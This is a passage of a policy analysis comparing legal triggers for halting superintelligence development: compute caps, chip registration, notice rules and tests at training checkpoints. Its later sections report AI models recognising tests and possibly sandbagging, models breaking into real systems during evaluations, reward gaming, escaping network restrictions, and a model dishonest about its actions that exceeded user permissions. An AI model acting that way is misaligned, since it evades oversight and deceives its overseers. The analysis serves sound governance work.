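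The wording leaves room for argument. An advanced system is one that "was trained" above the threshold, and in January no such system exists. A court would probably read the definition to include planned runs, since otherwise the phrase about initiating a run would have very little effect. The developer must also be building the system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and Kwon and Casper say only that automating a company's own research would arguably qualify.

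Their main objection is that companies must hand over information only on request, and officials must first know whom to ask. They conclude that a company could run a highly capable system undetected for years unless an employee spoke out or the company released it. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, strongly supports the bill but makes a related criticism. The post, which gives its author's own views, regrets that nothing requires developers to disclose a system before training begins or before staff start to use it.

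For the best-known companies, the objection seems overstated. The department knows OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and it could ask each for a list of every system above the threshold. Under the Act, the materials it may request "may include" code, weights and so on, so those examples aren't exhaustive. The objection is much stronger for a company that lies, or one that few people have heard of.

Congress could deal with the unknown company by requiring developers to register, as New York's law does, or by choosing a condition that is easier to see from outside. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes a House bill, the ATOMIC Act, which would have the Energy Department test AI systems for nuclear dangers. The bill covers companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. That threshold would miss a company that reached the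 same ability for less money, but accountants and investors can see spending even when nobody outside the company has seen the model.

It also gives some sense of how severe the fines in S. 2938 would be. A company at the $2 billion threshold has spent $400 million a year on average, and a year of minimum fines would cost it $365 million. A company that spends many times more could treat the minimum as a business expense.

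But even perfect information would not let the department stop internal use. If the example developer registers, answers every request and lets the department test the model, it may keep using the model internally for as long as it likes. The department could warn Congress that a superintelligence was likely to arise, but Congress would then have to pass another law to stop it.

### Why published weights make release the last chance

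Most critics of release triggers want earlier rules in addition to a rule at release. The MIRI post says that disclosure before deployment would give the government "much-needed situational awareness", and that the testing programme would build technical skill and set a precedent for mandatory evaluation. But its author doesn't think the Act alone would prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations' article argues for regulation before development but still calls testing before deployment necessary. Kwon and Casper accept that an assessment before deployment works when deployment is a discrete event.

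Open publication is the clearest case of such an event. By contrast, when a company offers a model online, it keeps the weights and can later block a user, add a filter or shut the service down. A daily fine suits this arrangement because the total grows while the service runs and the company can end the violation at any time.

A company that publishes the weights gives up that control, and it can't recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. Safeguards don't help much, since users can train them away. The Centre for Future Generations' article puts the cost of removing a model's safety mechanisms as low as $200. Limited sharing can have the same result. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks someone had posted them publicly.

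S. 2938 covers publication, but its daily penalty is poorly suited to it. The Act defines deploying as "an action taken" by the developer, and uploading the weights may take only an afternoon. If a court counted only that day, the minimum fine would be $1 million. If it counted every day the weights remained available, the fine would grow indefinitely and the developer could not stop it. Neither fine would recover the weights. To prevent publication, the law would need a waiting period after the developer gives notice, long enough for officials to test the model and for a court to forbid its release.

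Before a model's weights are published, officials have to deal with one company and secure a limited number of computers, unless someone has stolen the weights. After publication, they would have to find everyone with a copy. The Act's duties would technically apply to many of these people, because a covered developer includes anyone who "owns" or "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce. But the department would have to contact thousands of people it doesn't know, many of them in countries where the Act has no force.

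## Acting before training starts: compute caps, permits and notice

Before a training run starts, there are no weights to steal, publish or use in secret. A rule that applies at this point can stop a superintelligence from being built, while any later rule may have to control one that already exists. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on research he did at MIRI, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it makes sense to brake now because the driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it.

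Waiting also makes enforcement harder. Until a dangerous model exists, inspectors only have to check that nobody is training one. After that, they also have to check what people use it for, and the same model on the same chips might be used to answer customers or to design its successor. Large-scale training is easier to observe because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

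The drawback of a rule that applies before training starts is that it has to rely on a proxy for ability, usually the amount of computation, so its success depends on how well that proxy tracks danger over the years.

### A cap on the size of training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It shares much of its text with the draft treaty discussed earlier, including the promise in Article I not to develop superintelligence. For legal purposes, it defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the agreement worldwide, possibly for decades.

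The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need a permit, and anyone could carry out a smaller run without telling the authorities. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and developers have already exceeded the cap many times. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

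Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they cap training computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They set the cap below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, to allow for improvements in algorithms. Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They compare the cap to the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the great powers to scrap existing warships.

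The 10²² line has a more practical basis. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a common data-centre chip, take about a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. Models trained with about this much compute have so far seemed harmless. Requiring permits above the line would also let the authorities see whether algorithms were still improving despite the agreement.

To get a permit, a government would report the planned run to the coalition's technical body before it starts, along with the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese official's signature to train a model with a three-hundredth of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3. The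 body could also demand checkpoints and order a pause, so the scheme wouldn't rely entirely on the initial approval.

The agreement sets a separate limit for existing models. It treats any further training of them as post-training and bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these have published weights. No authority can stop people from running the published models, but one might be able to stop people from making large changes to them.

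Suppose the example developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly from January to the end of March. If officials could act only once training started, they would have about eleven hours before the run passed the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule has to apply to the plan in December.

### Tracking chips and checking their use

Authorities can enforce a cap on computation only if they know who has the chips. The agreement requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to stay outside the system is too slow for a banned run. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work together on one task.

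The 16-chip line is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think authorities can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. An earlier draft, which Scher described in August 2025, set the line at eight chips, and they write in the later version that the technical body might have to return to that figure.

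Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters would move them into bigger buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would submit a register within 120 days and update it every 90 days.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher guessed that about three factories make the main processors. China's domestic supply chain is a growing exception.

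Inspectors would then have to distinguish training from ordinary use. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly share the updates each has calculated for the model's weights. Groups that only run a finished model need to communicate much less. Slow connections between groups would therefore make a large run impractical while leaving a chat service almost unaffected. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work an owner declares and compare the results, or measure a building's power use. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

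Scher called research on these methods early-stage and warned that better techniques for training across distant sites could let developers get around the limit on connections. Chips that report securely on their own use could replace many inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

### Rules that require only notice

The existing rules that apply before training are much milder. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, described earlier, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The notice must include information showing that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it. If the Commission discovers a model that nobody reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk, and it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever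 is higher.

If the example developer settles its plan on 10 December, it must notify the Commission by 24 December. If it settles the plan on 31 December and starts training the next day, it has until 14 January, by which time the run will have used about three times the compute threshold.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took a similar approach. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to describe planned and current training, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report their location and capacity. That threshold is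 roughly 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the threshold in the MIRI proposal. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Such rules would solve one problem with S. 2938, which lets officials request information but may leave them not knowing whom to ask. They would also lay some of the groundwork for a ban, such as a register of large runs and an established way to count FLOP. But neither rule lets officials refuse a run, so a developer that expected its model to become superintelligent could say so in its notice and still train it.

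### Stopping the data centres

A still earlier trigger would apply when a company builds the data centre. Sanders introduced the data-centre bill mentioned earlier as S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 25 March 2026, six months before his superintelligence bill. S. 4214 would immediately halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

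The halt would end only after Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects, including job losses, electricity bills and union labour, and expressly lifted it. One of those laws must require federal approval of AI products before release. None of them has to restrict training or ban superintelligence, so a rule that applies at release could replace the earliest trigger.

Leahy and Alfour oppose banning new data centres in the United States alone. Besides citing the other routes described earlier, they argue that existing data centres can run more powerful models as algorithms improve, perhaps eventually a superintelligence. S. 4214 would slow this because it also forbids upgrades, but companies could keep training on the chips they have.

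The bill partly addresses their point about companies building abroad, since it would prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. But the bill would not stop a rival that makes its own chips, and they see no reason for China to copy the ban.

### How quickly a cap loses its force

How soon a compute cap becomes outdated depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, then after *t* years a run at the cap is equivalent to *r*ᵗ × 10²⁴ FLOP at today's efficiency. Companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so this estimate assumes that a frontier run today uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the cap. A legal run matches today's frontier run when *r*ᵗ = 500, or *t* = ln 500 / ln *r*.

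The result depends heavily on *r*, and researchers disagree about its value. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, taken from a 2024 study that mostly covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the same figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates between about 3 and 4.

These figures may miss much of what developers gain from post-training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training adds another factor of 3 a year, which would make the combined rate about 9. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and found faster progress than earlier studies had, though the results were broadly consistent. Epoch AI's *The least understood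 driver of AI progress* says the computation needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. A rate of 6 is a reasonable middle value for illustration.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest estimates. For each level of ability, it measures how fast the least computation used to reach that level fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16× per year, and an average with subjective weights was 60× per year.

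| Yearly improvement | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches a 5 × 10²⁶ run of today | Years until a 10²² FLOP run matches a 10²⁴ run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The last column matters because runs below 10²² FLOP need no permit. At the slowest rate, in a little over four years someone could legally and privately train the equivalent of a run that is banned today.

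The 60-fold rate is probably too high for planning. Its author expects about 20 for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A rate of 2 corresponds to nine years, and a rate of 200 to fourteen months. A reader of the longer version of the post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, thought rates of 16 to 26 plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for real algorithmic progress. The cost of reproducing GPT-2, which Leahy and Alfour cite, fell almost 600-fold over about seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year, including savings from cheaper hardware. But GPT-2 is an old, small model that few companies had much reason to make cheaper. A government designing a cap should count post-training, because developers will use it. Two to four years therefore seems a more sensible planning figure than six.

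### Why the proposal restricts research as well

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as algorithms improve, and the agreement allows this. The technical body can propose new thresholds, which either the United States or China can veto. In an emergency, its director can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it.

Lowering the cap works only while a dangerous run still needs enough chips for inspectors to find them. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 10²² FLOP after about four years to block the same abilities, an amount 16 chips can perform in a week. The 16-chip threshold would also have to fall, reaching a single H100 in about two and a half years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that the amount of monitored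 computing power has to grow or start large. If progress continued, Scher and colleagues write, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. According to the 2024 study they rely on, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A secret improvement of that size would give inspectors little warning. An approach other than deep learning, today's dominant method, might need far less computation from the start.

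The agreement therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An office within the technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must ban. Countries may not permit anyone to fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

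The boundary of forbidden research would be hard to draw. Epoch AI suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms. The agreement's definition of training methods includes selecting and generating data, so it could cover work on data, and inspectors would see the data for any run that needs a permit. But a team could make a model more capable just by compiling a cleaner collection of textbooks, which doesn't look like forbidden research.

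Verifying compliance with the research ban would require monitoring researchers. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors inside companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite a common view that only hundreds are critical to frontier models. The ban might also violate the US First Amendment. Scher points to federal limits on nuclear and cryptographic information as precedents, but says the main court cases about them left the constitutional question unsettled.

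### Gains that the cap doesn't count

The cap assumes that more capable models need larger training runs, which is less true now that post-training contributes so much. The agreement would also leave the strongest existing models available as starting points for further training, and these get stronger with each month the agreement is delayed. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to this training. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 0.02% of the original run, far below the roughly 1% that was typical of fine-tuning. But 16 hidden chips could do that much training in about 73 days, if the model fits on them.

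Developers can also improve results by using more computation when they run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer. The cap doesn't cover this computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is an early sign of trouble for their plan, and they would have the technical body retest old models in case new prompting methods make them more capable. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through use alone. That judgment is less reassuring now that OpenAI's staff have used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug its own training.

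The text defines a training run broadly, but it is unclear whether successive runs on the same model count towards one total. A developer could argue that a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP, each starting from the last one's weights, never required a permit. A cumulative count, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would close this gap in the text. Even without one, inspectors would probably notice the pattern in monitored data centres, and a developer using sixteen hidden chips instead would need two years to finish the sequence.

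### Harmless models that exceed the cap

A cap set below the dangerous level will, by design, ban many harmless models. If DeepSeek-V3 was safe in 2025, a new model of the same size would probably be safe too, yet the agreement would forbid it. People could still use existing models, and Scher and colleagues rely on this to preserve most of the benefits. But those models would gradually become outdated, and developers could update them only within the post-training limit.

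The technical body could make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This should help a company whose model does one job, like driving, because an inspector can see that it was trained on road scenes. It won't help much with a general assistant, whose broad abilities are what the agreement is meant to limit. The United States and China could each veto an exception, so approval of a third country's hospital project might depend on relations between them.

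### Finding a hidden run

A government or company that wanted to cheat would have to keep a cluster hidden for a length of time that depends on the cluster's size. Scher and colleagues compare these times with a schedule for finding clusters after the agreement takes effect. Their figures assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed in a low-precision number format.

| Hidden chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have registered clusters this size |
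|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Authorities would find most sizes of cluster shortly before they could finish a banned run, but only if algorithms don't improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, 100 chips could then do the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days. The schedule also conflicts with the agreement's main text, which gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above the size threshold.

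The largest data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with 100,000 of them needs as much power as a city. Satellites can spot the substations, power lines and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that none has been converted into a data centre.

Finding smaller sites would take police work, such as checking sales records, interviewing cooling engineers, making undercover purchases and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would fill ten secret sites of 10,000 chips, and each site could exceed the cap in little more than a day.

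A country that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the inspection requires the consent of the coalition's executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, where the most worrying sites would be. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. A refusal would at least look suspicious, and the agreement allows sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes when there is credible evidence of a violation.

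A country could also break the agreement openly. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months, leaving other governments little time to respond. Destroying the world's AI chips might give them a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues reject this option because it would also end the safe use of existing models.

In the version published in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) say the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today" but that further advances could weaken it. In his talk, Scher was most doubtful about finding small data centres and checking compliance with the research ban. For the research ban, he said the plan was to "throw a bunch of methods at the problem and hope that it works".

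He also worried that governments would act too late. Once AI systems do most of the research, interviewing scientists will reveal little about it. Inspectors would have to work out whether anyone was using an existing model to build a better one, and a ban before training is supposed to make that kind of monitoring unnecessary.

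## Acting during training: tests at checkpoints with power to halt

A compute cap stops a training run because of its size, whether the run would have produced a harmless model or a superintelligence. A rule that applies during training can use better evidence, because there is a partly trained model to examine. The developer would test checkpoints during the run and would have to stop it when a measured ability came too close to a level the law forbids. The gap between the stopping point and the forbidden level is the safety margin.

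Under such a rule, a large run that produces an ordinary model can finish, and an unusually efficient run is still covered if the duty to test starts at a low enough level of compute. The halt also comes before most staff and customers rely on the model. METR argues for early testing because a model can do harm before release and because training is harder to undo than use. Taking a model offline ends the danger from customers, but after training stops the company still has weights that someone could steal. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what a model will be able to do, and not to train one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants a test before widespread internal use.

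The weakness is that dangerous runs may begin. The ban then depends on whether the tests happen often enough and reveal enough.

### Testing intervals in current policies

Developers already test models during training under their own safety policies. OpenAI's first policy, from late 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Effective compute is FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. Each time, engineers would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

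*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* defended testing at every doubling of compute by citing in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. That ability had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so a dangerous one might emerge over a threefold increase or less, and Anthropic's longer interval at the time could miss it. Testing at every doubling puts at least two tests within a fivefold increase, while testing at every tripling may put only one.

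OpenAI's policy has since changed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI also evaluates models during training, but the formal safety reviews it describes are required before a model moves from one stage to the next.

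METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that other companies' policies also typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. But a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

European rules come closer to a legal duty. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.2, signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at trigger points during development and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. The developer chooses the trigger points, which can depend on time, compute or stage of development. Kwon and Casper point out that the developer also judges which later changes are "material" enough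 to require a new assessment. Under a ban, someone other than the developer would have to make both decisions.

Companies also do not treat their controls on training as obligations to the authorities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law, applies its risk assessments to models released externally and only in some cases to internal ones.

### How often to test

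A law could set the interval between tests by compute, time or a measured jump in ability. Each works badly at some point in the example model's development.

The example developer uses compute at a steady pace from the start of January to the end of March. If it has to test at every doubling, the tests come close together in January, but after the developer has used half the compute in mid-February, the next test isn't due until pre-training ends six weeks later. Post-training might then never trigger another test, because it has usually added too little compute to double the total. Counting effective compute would help, since the post-training gain that Heim and Koessler cite equals roughly two to four doublings. But the developer would then have to estimate how much post-training has improved the model, which is what the test was meant to measure.

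A fixed interval, such as two weeks, has no such gap, and an inspector can check it against a calendar. But a developer with twice as many chips does twice as much training between tests. The remaining option is to continuously track a measure that takes little compute and run the full set of tests whenever it jumps. This fails if that measure doesn't detect the ability that matters. A sensible statute would combine all three and require a test at whichever point came first.

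### How large a margin to leave

The margin below the forbidden level has to cover whatever the model could gain before the next test. Let *T* be the forbidden level, *d* the time the measured ability takes to double, and Δ the time between tests. Between two tests the ability grows by a factor of 2^(Δ/*d*). The developer must therefore stop the run once a result reaches *T* ÷ 2^(Δ/*d*), because the model would otherwise reach *T* by the next test.

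METR's time horizon, a widely used measure, is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests six months apart. To avoid crossing the legal limit before the next test, a developer would have to stop at about 35% of it. For example, if the law forbade models that could complete 100-hour tasks, training would have to end when the model reached a time horizon of about 35 hours.

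But the four-month rate compares finished models from different training runs, not growth within one run. A run starts with a model that can do nothing and may end a few months later with one that outperforms its predecessor. The example developer's whole run, from January until staff get access in June, takes five months. If tests happen every six months, the developer could train the model from start to finish without testing it.

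No one has published a typical rate of growth within a run, so the right-hand columns below use an invented one. In this example, post-training lifts the model from one-hour to 16-hour tasks in two months. That is four doublings, or one every half-month.

| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Stop at | Growth if ability doubles every half-month | Stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
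| 6 months | 2.8× | 35% of the limit | 4,096× | 0.02% of the limit |
| 3 months | 1.7× | 59% | 64× | 1.6% |
| 1 month | 1.2× | 84% | 4× | 25% |
| Quarter of a month | 1.04× | 96% | 1.4× | 71% |

If growth within a run is even close to this fast, tests at long intervals are useless and even monthly tests require a large margin. Weekly testing would be much more practical, at least during post-training.

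Testing also takes time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI first said that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. If training continues during a 25-day assessment like this one, those days count towards the interval and, at the half-month rate, allow a threefold gain on their own. So either the run has to stop during the assessment or the margin has to grow. OpenAI took a version of the first option. As soon as it had doubts, it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

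The margin must also allow for tests that understate ability. If a test might show only half of what the model can do, the stopping point halves too. With monthly tests and ability doubling every half-month, training would have to halt at 12.5% of the limit. The calculation works only for measures that can sensibly double, such as task length. A model that scores 60% on an exam can't double its score, and "35% of superintelligence" has no clear meaning. For most abilities, regulators would have to set the margin by judgement.

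### Forecasts before and during a run

A developer would like to know before January whether its run will reach the limit. Pre-training is the easier part to forecast, because a model's skill at predicting text improves fairly smoothly as compute grows. The usual measure of that skill is perplexity, which is lower for better models. If a text has *N* pieces and the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th, given those before it, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ). A model that gives every piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

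OpenAI wants the industry to use perplexity as a shared yardstick. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they called perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and would combine it with other evaluations. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold.

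OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), on the Greek site InfoCom. A perplexity limit could therefore help with pre-training, where forecasts are already most reliable, but would miss much of what post-training adds. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

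A base model's raw scores can mislead, and the remedy is to give each checkpoint brief post-training before testing it, as OpenAI's first policy required. But the full reinforcement-learning run may add much more ability than a few days of tuning reveal, and its effect becomes clear only as it happens. Tuning a model to display dangerous abilities also creates a more dangerous copy, which the developer has to guard and should delete.

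### When test results stop being informative

When a model gets the maximum score on a test, the developer learns only that it is at least that capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers during training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public, and had experts direct the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Those assessments determined the rating. A checkpoint rule that relied on ExploitBench could not have detected further gains, so the law would have to require harder tests before models reached the top score on existing ones.

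Models can also recognise that they are in a test. In 2025 Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, though only in a single experimental run. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but a capability limit could fail if the model deliberately underperforms. In 2025 OpenAI was still developing evaluations for this risk, which suggests that nobody had a dependable way to detect it. A fixed allowance for error won't solve the problem, because the error could grow as the model improves.

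Behavioural tests have failed in practice. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security evaluations, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment that severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff used a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures its existing tests had missed, so it cut off access and wrote new tests. But internal tests did catch problems in GPT‑6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, and OpenAI scrapped the release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and exceeded the permission users had given it.

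A law could require developers to halt training when they can't test a model reliably. A developer whose model recognised most of its tests as tests would then have to halt even if every score looked safe. Altman and Brockman suggest something similar, since their first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

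### Safety cases and who decides

A threshold rule lets a run continue unless a test shows danger, so a weak or inconclusive test favours the developer. A safety case instead requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe, and if the evidence is poor, the run stops. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain in this way why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

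OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It said that developers "should be required" to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended contents:

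- measurements of whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block the run
- records of the model's actions that nobody can alter
- live monitoring that can pause a run automatically
- repeated attempts to break out of the test environment, using checkpoints from the run itself

Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*). The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would also pause if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

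This is the most detailed plan for checkpoint control that a leading developer has published, but it has two gaps as a model for a ban. It covers only reinforcement learning, so a developer could finish pre-training without a safety case. And everyone with a veto works for the company. OpenAI's safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may also oversee decisions, and *All the lab's AI safety plans* describes similar internal councils at Google DeepMind. The members may be conscientious, but the company loses money when a run stops. InfoCom notes that Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. A ban would need to give a veto to at least one public official with access to the test results. The officials in S. 2938 would have no veto.

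Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. But during training the system keeps changing, so the case has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer can make a reasonable argument about the next week of training, but can hardly make one about the next six months. Each approval should therefore expire at the next checkpoint.

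### The pauses of 2026

Whether a large training run could be stopped and restarted was a fairly theoretical question until 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each did it several times. That July, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations the same month and found break-ins there too.

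| When | What the developer stopped | Why | How long, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded recent reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training lost; resumed from an earlier checkpoint |
| After the July incident | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Hugging Face incident and signs of Critical hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks |
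| Until 28 August | OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Same | Restarted under stricter security |
| August | Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Its models' break-ins | Several weeks; most had resumed by 31 August |
| From 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A model in training got past network restrictions | 11 days |

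The details come mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, and from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* for the September pause. These are the companies' own accounts, and journalists who reported the same pauses relied largely on what the companies told them.

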